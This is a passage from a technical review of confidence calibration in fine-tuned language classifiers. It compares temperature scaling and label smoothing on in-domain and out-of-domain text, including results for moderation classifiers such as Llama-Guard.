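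Masked-word calibration is a poor predictor of classification calibration. RoBERTa was better calibrated on HellaSWAG's words than on SWAG's, but its calibration error as a classifier was over six times as large on HellaSWAG. Estimating how likely a word is to fill a gap is a different task from estimating how likely one of four endings is to be correct. The pretrained model's masked-word calibration error was highest on TwitterPPDB, so part of the difficulty with tweets may predate fine-tuning.

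He and colleagues also plotted the encoder's vectors before and after fine-tuning on QQP, using t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. Fine-tuning spread out inputs from the same domain and made inputs from different domains harder to tell apart. Such plots can distort distances, so a numerical test is more informative. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured how far new inputs lay from the training data in RoBERTa's vector space and used that distance to detect text from another dataset.

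With IMDb film reviews as the familiar text and SST-2 sentences as the new text, the pretrained encoder separated the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996). A threshold that accepted 95% of the IMDb reviews as familiar accepted only 0.4% of the SST-2 sentences. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on IMDb, the AUROC fell to 0.893 and the share of SST-2 sentences accepted rose to 62%.

Fine-tuning made the encoder worse at separating sources but better at separating topics. When the new text came from the same news collection but belonged to categories missing from the training data, fine-tuning improved the AUROC from 0.550 to 0.877. This trade-off is reasonable for a classifier, since the source of a review usually has no bearing on whether it is favourable.

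Together, these experiments show that the pretrained model is fairly well calibrated on masked words, that fine-tuning blurs the differences between domains, and that confidence rises on all kinds of text. They do not show that the blurring causes the rise, because the masked-word figures all come from the model before fine-tuning, and Uppaal and colleagues measured distances rather than calibration.

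### Shortcuts and low error on familiar text

A shortcut is a superficial cue that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Suppose a news classifier relies on the word "oil" to recognise business stories, and this cue is right 95% of the time in the training domain. If the classifier gives these predictions a confidence of 0.95, its ECE on them is zero. On text from another outlet, the cue might be right only 60% of the time. Because the word is still present, the classifier's confidence stays at 0.95, and its ECE rises to 35 points. A second classifier that uses the whole story could do much better on unfamiliar text, but tests in the training domain would not reveal this if both classifiers had the same accuracy and ECE there.

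Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for reliance on shortcuts in five pretrained models fine-tuned on eight datasets. For each prediction, they found the three words or symbols that most influenced the output. They counted the prediction as relying on a shortcut if these were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset. More than half of the predictions met this test for every model and dataset.

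A model can rely heavily on keywords and still have low calibration error. On AG News, 92% to 97% of predictions relied on shortcuts by this measure, yet every model had an ECE of about 1 point. In one case, a model labelled a World story about the United States seeking better ties with "oil-rich Venezuela" as Business.

Bihani and Rayz make the stronger claim that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results support this only in part. On CoLA, a set of grammaticality judgements, BERT had the most shortcut predictions (67%) and the lowest ECE (11 points). But on TREC, a question-classification dataset, it had the most shortcut predictions (97%) and the highest ECE (39 points). They also describe RoBERTa as relying on more shortcuts than DeBERTa, but shortcut predictions averaged 80% for RoBERTa and 83% for DeBERTa across their eight datasets.

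Some of the calibration figures are doubtful too. All five models have an ECE of 44 to 47 points on SST-2, although their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are above 90%. With two labels, such a large error would require confidences close to 50% on nearly every sentence, but Chen and colleagues found a mean confidence of 98% on the same dataset. The measure of shortcuts is also broad, because a word like "President" can be a good reason to label a story as world news.

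Chen and colleagues tested their models on other domains, which Bihani and Rayz did not. One of their test sets, HANS, targets a known shortcut in natural language inference. Models often assume that a hypothesis follows from the premise if it uses the same words. To give an invented example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" uses the same words as "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not follow from it. The table gives results for T5 fine-tuned on MNLI. Its third test set, ANLI, consists of examples that people wrote to make models fail.

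| Test data | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence, right answers (%) | Mean confidence, wrong answers (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5 | 96.5 | 84.1 | 8.4 |
| HANS | 55.1 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 37.3 |
| ANLI | 31.3 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 54.3 |

On HANS, the model's accuracy was barely above chance, but its confidence was about 92%. On ANLI, it was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Neither result was apparent from the MNLI figures.

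Both test sets are deliberately hard, and a change of domain does not always have this effect. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on DynaSent, a difficult sentiment dataset, and tested them on easier Amazon reviews. RoBERTa's ECE fell from 17.1 to 12.5 points. T5's ECE hardly changed, at 8.4 and 8.7 points, because its accuracy and confidence rose together. Even so, T5's confidence in wrong answers increased from 75% to 87%.

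### Overfitting, forgetting or shortcuts

Kong and colleagues attribute overconfidence to overfitting. Pretrained models have far more parameters than a small labelled dataset can constrain, so they can fit its labels closely, assigning them very high probability. In one of their comparisons, BERT raised accuracy from 83.9% to 87.4% but also raised ECE from 4.0 to 9.5 points. If overfitting is the cause, confidence should grow with the closeness of the fit, whether or not the pretrained features are preserved. The training curves are consistent with this, as are Tomihari and Sato's results. When they trained the head alone before the rest of the model, its larger weights reduced later changes to the encoder's features but could make calibration worse, so overconfidence can arise without much forgetting.

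Growth in the logits cannot by itself explain why RoBERTa was more confident on WikiText than on QQP, because with two labels, multiplying all the logits by the same factor never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Something else must determine which inputs receive widely separated logits. Forgetting could be responsible, if the encoder now treats unrelated passages like familiar examples of one label. A shortcut could have the same effect, if the classifier treats the absence of shared words as strong evidence against a paraphrase.

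If forgetting causes overconfidence, a classifier that keeps its pretrained features should be better calibrated on new text. He and colleagues found this for several methods, but many of these also lowered accuracy on the training domain. This suggests a looser fit, which would also reduce confidence if overfitting were the cause. Adapters leave the pretrained weights frozen, yet their ECE was only slightly lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning on TwitterPPDB (9.8 points against 10.1) and was higher on HellaSWAG (11.1 against 8.8). In another model that He and colleagues tested, WikiText passages remained easy to distinguish from other text in the encoder's vectors, but the classifier was still too confident about them, so separating domains in the encoder is evidently not enough if the head does not use the difference.

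An experiment on a larger model also favours overfitting as the explanation. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) compares fine-tuning Llama3-8B on science questions it could already answer with fine-tuning on questions it could not. On the known material, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. On the unknown material, accuracy and confidence rose together. If forgetting were the main cause, one might expect unfamiliar material to harm calibration more, because the model has to change more to learn it. But the test questions came from the training domain, so the result is only indirect evidence about a change of domain.

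The shortcut explanation predicts more specifically that errors will be frequent and confident wherever a familiar cue points to the wrong label. Results on HANS fit this prediction well, and its sentences are short and simple, so unfamiliar language is unlikely to have caused the failure. Shortcuts do not explain why confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off, but they are compatible with logit growth, because continued training can raise the model's confidence in the wrong answers that a shortcut produces on new text.

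None of these experiments varies one cause while holding the others fixed. To separate overfitting from forgetting, researchers would need to take classifiers that have the same training loss but whose encoders changed by different amounts, and test them on the same out-of-domain text. To isolate shortcuts, they would also need two sets of new texts that are similar except that the cues from training still predict the label in only one set.

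## Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a fine-tuned classifier's confidence without retraining the model. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, which the developer chooses using held-out labelled examples. This removes more than half of the calibration error of BERT and RoBERTa on text from the training domain. On text from a new domain, the same temperature sometimes helps almost as much and sometimes does nothing, depending on how close it is to the best temperature for that text.

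### One number for every prediction

Temperature scaling is an old idea that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made a standard correction for neural networks. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and a temperature $T > 0$, the corrected probabilities are

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures lower the confidence towards $1/K$, and lower ones raise it towards 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 at $T = 1$, 0.51 at $T = 2$ and 0.87 at $T = 0.5$. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) notes that a developer who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1.

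Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted label and the accuracy never change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction of the logits preserves every prediction.

Temperature scaling can change the order of examples by confidence if there are more than two labels. For instance, one example might have probabilities of 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185, and another 0.51, 0.489 and 0.001. At $T = 2$ their confidences become 0.48 and 0.49, so the second example now ranks slightly higher.

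A temperature above 1 lowers confidence on every example unless its logits are all equal. It therefore cannot correct a classifier that is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. The correction also ignores where the text came from. If a pair of tweets and a pair of Quora questions have the same logits, they get the same corrected confidence. With two labels whose logits differ by $d$, that confidence is

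$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}.$$

A temperature that calibrates a two-label classifier on one domain will therefore calibrate it on another only if predictions with the same $d$ are right equally often in both.

### Fitting the temperature

Guo and colleagues choose the temperature that minimises log loss on held-out data. The loss is easy to minimise because it is a convex function of $1/T$. Mattei and Loureiro show that it has a single minimum as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. If the classifier gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so minimising it pushes every confidence towards 1. This can happen by chance with a small held-out set. A classifier with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples. One safeguard is to keep the temperature at or above 1.

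The studies of BERT-sized encoders chose the temperature with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Desai and Durrett tried every value from 0.01 to 5.00 in steps of 0.01. They had stored the logits, so they did not need to rerun the encoder, and all their searches together took under 15 minutes on an ordinary processor. Another option is to choose the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy.

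These criteria can lead to different temperatures. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, 60 have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 90%, and 40 have a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 60%. If there are two labels, a temperature of 1.34 corrects the more confident group exactly, but the other group needs 2.09, so no single temperature corrects both. Minimising log loss gives 1.40, minimising ECE gives 1.34, and matching mean confidence to accuracy gives 1.51. Each of these reduces ECE from 7 points to between 2 and 3.

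Whatever the criterion, the developer assumes that the held-out examples resemble the text the classifier will later be used on. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, which is no longer true when the test domain changes.

### An in-domain temperature on new text

Desai and Durrett fitted a temperature for BERT and RoBERTa on the development half of each training dataset, then applied it to the test halves of that dataset and the new one. The table gives ECE averaged over five runs.

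| Fine-tuning → new data | Model | In-domain, uncorrected | In-domain, scaled | Out-of-domain, uncorrected | Out-of-domain, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 2.54 | 1.14 | 7.03 | 3.61 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.93 | 0.84 | 3.62 | 1.46 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | BERT | 2.71 | 0.97 | 8.51 | 7.15 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.33 | 0.88 | 9.55 | 7.86 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | BERT | 2.49 | 0.85 | 12.62 | 12.83 |
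| | RoBERTa | 1.76 | 0.76 | 11.93 | 11.22 |

Temperature scaling removes between 55% and 66% of the in-domain calibration error and leaves RoBERTa with an error below 1 point on all three tasks. RoBERTa's error on SNLI, 0.84 points, is not much more than sampling noise would produce for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

Temperature scaling works about equally well on all three tasks in-domain, but its out-of-domain results differ sharply between the three pairs. On MNLI, it removes about half of BERT's calibration error and 60% of RoBERTa's. On TwitterPPDB, it removes less than a fifth for either model. On HellaSWAG, RoBERTa's error falls by 0.7 points, while BERT's rises slightly.

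### The best temperature for each dataset

To see why the corrections carry over unevenly, Desai and Durrett also searched for the best temperature on each new dataset. This search requires labels from the new domain, so it shows what correction was needed, but a developer without those labels could not have found that correction this way.

The "share covered" column below is the ratio of the two temperatures' logarithms, $\ln T_{\text{in}} / \ln T_{\text{new}}$. It is 100% if the in-domain temperature is exactly right for the new data and 0% if the in-domain temperature is 1.

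| Fine-tuning → new data | Model | Best T in-domain | Best T on new data | Share covered (%) | Error removed on new data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 1.20 | 1.41 | 53 | 49 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.16 | 1.25 | 67 | 60 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | BERT | 1.34 | 2.91 | 27 | 16 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.39 | 2.79 | 32 | 18 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | BERT | 0.99 | 3.61 | −1 | −2 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.10 | 2.77 | 9 | 6 |

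The six cases are in the same order in the last two columns. Scaling fails on HellaSWAG because the classifiers need almost no correction on SWAG, so the search returns a temperature close to 1.

For a four-choice item with logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, BERT's SWAG temperature of 0.99 gives a confidence of 0.81, which to two decimal places is the same as with no correction. The best temperature for HellaSWAG, 3.61, gives 0.41. For a three-label item with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the uncorrected confidence is 0.84. BERT's SNLI temperature lowers it to 0.79, and the best temperature for MNLI would lower it to 0.73. The in-domain temperature therefore leaves confidence 40 percentage points too high in the first example and 5 or 6 points too high in the second.

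BERT's temperatures for commonsense reasoning need some caution because they don't fit all the other results. A temperature of 0.99 changes the confidence on a four-choice item by at most about 0.4 points, but BERT's ECE on SWAG fell by 1.6 points after scaling. The 0.99 may be an average over the five runs, with some temperatures above 1 and some below. Scaling would then lower the ECE on SWAG in each run, while its opposite effects on HellaSWAG would mostly cancel out in the average.

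The temperature of 3.61 is also unlikely to suit all of HellaSWAG. BERT's uncorrected ECE was only 2.2 points on the development half, so such a high temperature would almost certainly have made the model underconfident there. How badly the SWAG temperature fails therefore depends on which half of HellaSWAG is used, as does the uncorrected error.

Desai and Durrett suggest that the best temperature may be closely related to the degree of distribution shift. If accuracy loss measures that degree, their results don't support this. RoBERTa loses 12 points of accuracy on MNLI, where its best temperature is 1.25, but only 4 points on TwitterPPDB, where its best temperature is 2.79.

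Faulty labels may account for part of the high temperature on the tweets. Suppose a classifier judges every pair correctly with a confidence of 0.999, but 8% of the labels are wrong, which is within the error rate of roughly 5% to 10% that the comparison with an expert's judgements suggested for the hand-made labels. Its measured accuracy is then 92%, and bringing its confidence down to 0.92 takes a temperature of about 2.8. Label errors, as well as differences in language, can therefore raise the best temperature on a new dataset.

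### Scaling models of different sizes

Dan and Roth applied the same procedure to BERT models of five sizes and to ALBERT. They chose each temperature to minimize ECE on development data from SNLI or QQP. The table gives their results for the classifiers fine-tuned on SNLI.

| Model (layers, width) | SNLI, uncorrected | SNLI, scaled | MNLI, uncorrected | MNLI, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2, 128) | 2.61 | 1.14 | 19.64 | 18.34 |
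| BERT (4, 256) | 3.64 | 1.23 | 15.61 | 12.92 |
| BERT (4, 512) | 3.63 | 0.80 | 14.55 | 11.16 |
| BERT (8, 512) | 4.46 | 1.41 | 15.43 | 9.38 |
| ALBERT (12, 768) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 8.36 | 8.13 |
| BERT-base (12, 768) | 2.70 | 1.30 | 7.25 | 4.06 |

After scaling, all six models have an ECE between 0.8 and 1.4 points on SNLI. The temperature fitted on SNLI fails for the smallest BERT on MNLI, where its ECE is still 18.3 points, compared with 4.1 for BERT-base. When Dan and Roth instead fine-tuned the smallest model on MNLI and fitted the temperature there, it was well calibrated, with an ECE of 1.8 points.

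Temperature scaling lowers calibration error on MNLI most for the model with the highest uncorrected error on SNLI. The eight-layer BERT has an uncorrected error of 4.5 points on SNLI, and scaling lowers its error on MNLI by 6.1 points. ALBERT's uncorrected error on SNLI is only 0.9 points, and scaling lowers its error on MNLI by 0.2. This happens because a classifier that is overconfident on familiar text gets a high temperature, which also lowers its confidence on new text. If the classifier is already well calibrated on familiar text, its temperature stays near 1 and it remains overconfident on new text.

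On TwitterPPDB, scaling lowers the ECE of the six models by 0.4 to 2.0 points, to between 7.1 and 8.1. BERT-base's ECE after scaling is 7.1, close to the 7.2 that Desai and Durrett report. On MNLI it is 4.1, also similar to their 3.6.

Even a temperature fitted on tweets does not fully calibrate the classifiers on tweets. When Dan and Roth used TwitterPPDB for both fine-tuning and scaling, the six models still had calibration errors of 2.1 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 when they used QQP for both. Noisy labels could again be part of the reason. They keep accuracy below 100% however far apart the logits are, but scaled confidence still approaches 1 as the distance grows, so no temperature can make the two match at every distance.

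### Outliers and changes of domain

Kong and colleagues write that temperature scaling cannot improve calibration on out-of-distribution data. But Xiao and colleagues found that the method lowered ECE more out-of-domain than in-domain. The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of input.

Kong and colleagues consider outliers, such as newsgroup posts on topics that the classifier has no label for. The ideal confidence on an outlier is $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of labels. No moderate temperature brings the confidence close to that, and a temperature high enough to do so would also make the classifier uncertain about familiar text. Suppose a classifier with 15 labels gives an outlier a confidence of 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over the other labels. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.54. Lowering it to 0.10 takes a temperature of about 12.6, which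 would also reduce the confidence on a familiar post from 0.999 to 0.13.

However, their own experiments show that scaling helps a little with outliers. They flagged inputs whose confidence was below a threshold and averaged the F1 score of these flags over thresholds up to 0.5.

| Training data | Outliers | Detection score, uncorrected | Detection score, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 2.7 | 6.6 |
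| 20 newsgroup topics | Film-review sentences | 21.7 | 32.6 |
| 100 scientific fields | 34 other fields | 23.1 | 28.1 |
| 134 scientific fields | News stories | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| 8 Yahoo question topics | 2 other topics | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| 10 Yahoo question topics | Restaurant reviews | 13.9 | 20.3 |

Scaling raised the score on all six datasets. The score rises as absolute confidence on outliers falls, so a temperature above 1 can improve it without separating outliers from familiar text any better. The gains are therefore consistent with the narrower claim that scaling cannot bring the confidence down to $1/K$, but they show that "cannot improve" is too strong.

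When Xiao and colleagues changed the domain, every new example still had a correct label, so confidence only had to fall to match accuracy. Their result is also about the reduction in ECE, which can be larger out-of-domain because there is more calibration error to remove.

In the earlier worked example, the in-domain temperature of 1.40 lowers mean confidence by 5.7 points in both domains. On familiar text, ECE falls by only 4.6 points, from 7.0 to 2.4, because the more confident group ends up slightly underconfident. On the new text, where accuracy is 56%, ECE falls by the full 5.7 points, from 29.0 to 23.3, but about four fifths of the error remains.

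Desai and Durrett's results fit this explanation. Measured in points, temperature scaling removed more calibration error out-of-domain than in-domain in three of their six cases: BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, and RoBERTa on TwitterPPDB. It removed a larger share of the original error out-of-domain in only one case, RoBERTa on MNLI.

A given temperature can also lower mean confidence more on new text than on familiar text, because it changes intermediate confidences most. With two labels, RoBERTa's QQP temperature of 1.39 lowers a confidence of 0.82 to 0.75, but one of 0.998 only to 0.989. Scaling therefore has more effect on new text if the classifier's confidence drops there, but little effect if confidence stays close to 1 while mistakes increase.

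Longer training could also have made scaling more effective in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. They trained for up to five epochs, while Desai and Durrett trained for at most three, and the extra epochs may have produced more in-domain overconfidence and so higher temperatures. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how the degree of domain shift affects calibration. Their recommendation to use temperature scaling is sensible, since it takes little compute and leaves accuracy unchanged, but the remaining error on new text may still not be small.

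### Moderation models and more flexible corrections

The same problem occurs with larger models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tests Llama-Guard models, which classify prompts and chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, on the WildGuardMix dataset. It compares a temperature fitted on another dataset, XSTest, with one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training set. The table gives ECE in points.

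| Model | Text classified | Uncorrected | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | Prompts | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| | Responses | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama-Guard2 | Prompts | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| | Responses | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama-Guard3 | Prompts | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| | Responses | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

The temperature fitted on XSTest lowers the error by at most 2.6 points, and it raises the error on responses for two of the three models. The temperature fitted on matching data lowers the error in every case but still leaves errors of 9 to 20 points. The choice of calibration data matters, but using a single temperature also limits how much scaling can reduce the error.

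More flexible corrections have more parameters to fit. Vector scaling gives each label its own multiplier and offset, as Platt scaling does for a single yes-or-no score. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Guo and colleagues compared these methods on text and found none consistently better than temperature scaling, but they used older networks and tested them in-domain.

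More flexible corrections still depend on the calibration data. They fit the relation between scores and accuracy in the training domain more closely, but that relation may not hold in other domains. For instance, Platt scaling's offset partly reflects how common a category was in the calibration data.

*Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier with several yes-or-no categories, reports such a failure. With Platt scaling or isotonic regression fitted on in-domain validation data, the classifier's average F1 score across categories was about 0.22 on a test set from another source. Separate decision thresholds for each category, chosen on that test set, gave 0.60. Because F1 measures decisions rather than probabilities, the result shows that the corrected scores were badly placed relative to the threshold, but not how large the calibration error was.

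The comparison in the same work is not evidence that temperatures carry over to new text better than more flexible corrections do. The work concludes that temperature scaling transfers, because temperatures and thresholds together raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.70 for a later version of the classifier. But the developers fitted both on 172 labelled examples from the new test set, an advantage that the Platt and isotonic corrections did not have. A temperature also adds nothing to a freely chosen threshold on a yes-or-no score, because moving the threshold alone can produce the same decisions.

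## Label smoothing and other training losses

A developer can also reduce overconfidence during fine-tuning by changing the loss. Label smoothing, the change researchers have studied most in text encoders, trains the classifier to give the correct label a probability slightly below 1. This makes BERT and RoBERTa clearly underconfident on text from the training domain. On text from a new domain, label smoothing can leave either far less calibration error than temperature scaling or more, depending on how overconfident the classifier would have been without smoothing.

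### The smoothed target

In ordinary cross-entropy, the target for a training example is a probability of 1 for the correct label $y$ and 0 for every other label. Desai and Durrett smooth it by moving a share $\alpha$ of the probability to the other $K-1$ labels:

$$t_k = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if } k = y,\\ \alpha/(K-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With three labels and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.9 for the correct label and 0.05 for each of the others. The loss becomes $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$, and its slope with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - t_k$. Training therefore stops pushing on the logits when the probabilities equal the targets. Under the softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so this happens when

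$$z_y - z_k = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.05} = \ln 18 \approx 2.89.$$

Ordinary cross-entropy loss always falls as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others widens, but with label smoothing, the loss rises if the gap widens past a certain point. When confidence in a correct answer goes from 0.90 to 0.99, the ordinary loss falls from 0.11 to 0.01, but the smoothed loss rises from 0.39 to 0.54.

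Many examples are ambiguous, so even a perfect classifier could not be sure of their labels. Suppose a label is correct with probability $q$ for a certain kind of input. With three labels, its average smoothed target is

$$0.9\,q + 0.05\,(1-q) = 0.05 + 0.85\,q.$$

A classifier that matched these targets exactly would assign a confidence of 0.90 to answers that are always right and 0.73 to answers that are right 80% of the time. On a test set where its accuracy is $A$, its average confidence would be $0.15A - 0.05$ below its accuracy, or 8.7 points at RoBERTa's 91.2% accuracy on SNLI. Minimizing the smoothed loss therefore produces some underconfidence on familiar text.

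### Results on familiar and new text

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with $\alpha = 0.1$ on each of their three training datasets. The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of these models with that of ordinarily trained ones, averaged over five runs. "Scaled" means they also applied a temperature fitted on the training domain.

| Fine-tuning → new data | Model | In-domain, ordinary | In-domain, smoothed | New data, ordinary | New data, ordinary and scaled | New data, smoothed |
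|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 2.54 | 7.12 | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.93 | 6.38 | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | BERT | 2.71 | 6.33 | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.33 | 6.11 | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | BERT | 2.49 | 10.01 | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.76 | 8.81 | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

Label smoothing raises RoBERTa's in-domain calibration error from about 2 points to between 6 and 9, and BERT's to between 6 and 10. But on HellaSWAG, it cuts RoBERTa's error from 11.9 points to 2.1.

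Desai and Durrett conclude that label smoothing is generally more effective out-of-domain. It has lower calibration error than ordinary training without temperature scaling in five of the six cases. But scaling takes almost no extra work, so a developer would more likely compare smoothing with ordinary training plus scaling, and smoothing has the lower error in only three of those six comparisons. Two of the three are on HellaSWAG, where scaling doesn't help. On MNLI, RoBERTa's error is 1.5 points with ordinary training plus scaling, and 4.5 with smoothing.

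The HellaSWAG results also come from the harder half of that dataset. BERT with ordinary training was already well calibrated on the other half, so smoothing could well have made calibration worse there.

### Small models and accuracy

Dan and Roth repeated the comparison with models of different sizes, also with $\alpha = 0.1$. Smoothing gave worse in-domain calibration than temperature scaling for every model. The table shows their results on the new domains, including how smoothing changed accuracy.

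| Model (layers, width) | MNLI, ordinary and scaled | MNLI, smoothed | Change in accuracy (points) | TwitterPPDB, ordinary and scaled | TwitterPPDB, smoothed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2, 128) | 18.34 | 3.65 | +8.8 | 7.70 | 5.07 | −0.4 |
| BERT (4, 256) | 12.92 | 6.17 | +5.3 | 8.07 | 5.28 | +1.7 |
| BERT (4, 512) | 11.16 | 6.82 | +6.3 | 7.50 | 6.32 | +1.4 |
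| BERT (8, 512) | 9.38 | 6.91 | +3.6 | 7.62 | 5.37 | +2.7 |
| ALBERT (12, 768) | 8.13 | 4.18 | +1.5 | 7.69 | 6.78 | +1.1 |
| BERT-base (12, 768) | 4.06 | 4.98 | +1.5 | 7.09 | 7.06 | +2.9 |

Smoothing helps the smaller models most. The two-layer BERT has an ECE of 18.3 points on MNLI after ordinary training and scaling, but 3.7 with smoothing. For BERT-base, scaling gives a lower ECE than smoothing on MNLI (4.1 against 5.0 points), as it did for RoBERTa in Desai and Durrett's experiments, and the two methods tie on the tweets.

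Dan and Roth write that label smoothing makes smaller models better calibrated than BERT-base out-of-domain. This holds for all five smaller models on TwitterPPDB, but only for the smallest BERT and ALBERT on MNLI, where the three models of intermediate size still have a higher calibration error than BERT-base.

Part of the improvement comes from accuracy, which rose in 11 of the 12 cases. The two-layer BERT labelled 47.7% of MNLI correctly without smoothing and 56.6% with it. If the model without smoothing was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 67%. With smoothing, mean confidence must be within one ECE of accuracy, so between 53% and 60%. Confidence therefore fell by 7 to 14 points while accuracy rose by 9, and both changes narrowed the gap between them. The accuracy with smoothing may be a copying error, because Dan and Roth give the same figure, 56.57%, for the next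 larger model without smoothing. However, the gains for the other models suggest that a large gain is plausible.

### Lower confidence or better knowledge of errors

A classifier trained with label smoothing could have a low ECE on new text for two reasons. Smoothing might lower its confidence mainly on the predictions that are likely to be wrong, or it might lower its confidence on almost all predictions by an amount that happens to cancel the overconfidence on some new datasets. Its confidence would help a user decide which answers to check only in the first case.

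Desai and Durrett's figures allow a rough test of the second explanation. The test assumes that smoothing left accuracy unchanged and that, in-domain, the ordinary model was overconfident by its ECE and the smoothed model underconfident by its own. Under these assumptions, smoothing lowered RoBERTa's confidence on SNLI by 1.9 + 6.4 = 8.3 points. If it lowered confidence by the same amount on MNLI, where the ordinary model was overconfident by 3.6 points, the smoothed model should be underconfident there by 8.3 − 3.6 = 4.7 points. Its actual ECE was 4.5. The table repeats the calculation for all six cases.

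| New data | Model | Fall in confidence in-domain | Ordinary ECE on new data | Predicted signed gap with smoothing | Measured ECE with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT | 9.7 | 7.0 | −2.6 | 3.7 |
| | RoBERTa | 8.3 | 3.6 | −4.7 | 4.5 |
| TwitterPPDB | BERT | 9.0 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 6.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 8.4 | 9.6 | +1.1 | 8.9 |
| HellaSWAG | BERT | 12.5 | 12.6 | +0.1 | 5.7 |
| | RoBERTa | 10.6 | 11.9 | +1.4 | 2.1 |

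In three cases, assuming that confidence falls by a constant amount predicts the size of the remaining error to within about a point. These include RoBERTa on HellaSWAG, label smoothing's most striking success in the paper. In the other three, the measured error is 6 to 8 points higher than predicted. Confidence may have fallen by the right amount on average but too little on some tweets and too much on others, or it may have fallen by a different amount than on Quora questions.

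A constant fall is only an approximation, and it does not explain why confidence fell so far on HellaSWAG. RoBERTa's mean confidence there was at most 54% without smoothing. With four choices, a confidence of 0.54 should drop by only about 4 points under the formula for the smoothed targets, but RoBERTa's ECE fell by nearly 10. Smoothing may have limited the growth of the logits on unfamiliar text more than its targets require, or it may have raised accuracy. Desai and Durrett do not report the smoothed models' accuracy.

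Xiao and colleagues similarly found that BERT-base fine-tuned with label smoothing had a lower ECE out-of-domain than in-domain. This is easy to explain if the classifier is underconfident in-domain, because its accuracy then falls towards its confidence when the domain changes. It would be odd if smoothing worked by giving the classifier better information about its errors, since there is no reason for that information to improve on unfamiliar text.

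### The order of right and wrong answers

None of these encoder studies reports how well a smoothed classifier ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. The best evidence comes from image models. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on ImageNet photographs and trained another model to label each pixel of a street scene. They changed only the amount of smoothing between runs.

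Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the models had to answer every input. As the models rejected more of their least confident answers, the smoothed models soon had a higher error rate than the ordinary ones on the answers they kept, and stronger smoothing made this worse. With error limited to 1%, the smoothed ImageNet models could answer almost nothing. In one street scene, an ordinary model and a smoothed one both misclassified part of the pavement as road, but the smoothed model was far more confident in its error.

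The smoothed targets keep examples in order, because $0.05 + 0.85q$ is higher for an answer that is more likely to be right. Xia and colleagues point out that a model's confidence follows the targets only where the model fits the data well. Elsewhere, the order depends on how training changes the logits.

The effect of smoothing on that push follows from the slopes. For a three-label classifier with $\alpha = 0.1$, smoothing lowers the target for the predicted label by 0.1 if the prediction is right and raises it by 0.05 if the prediction is wrong. If the prediction is wrong with probability $e$, the average extra downward push on its logit is

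$$0.1\,(1-e) - 0.05\,e = 0.1 - 0.15\,e.$$

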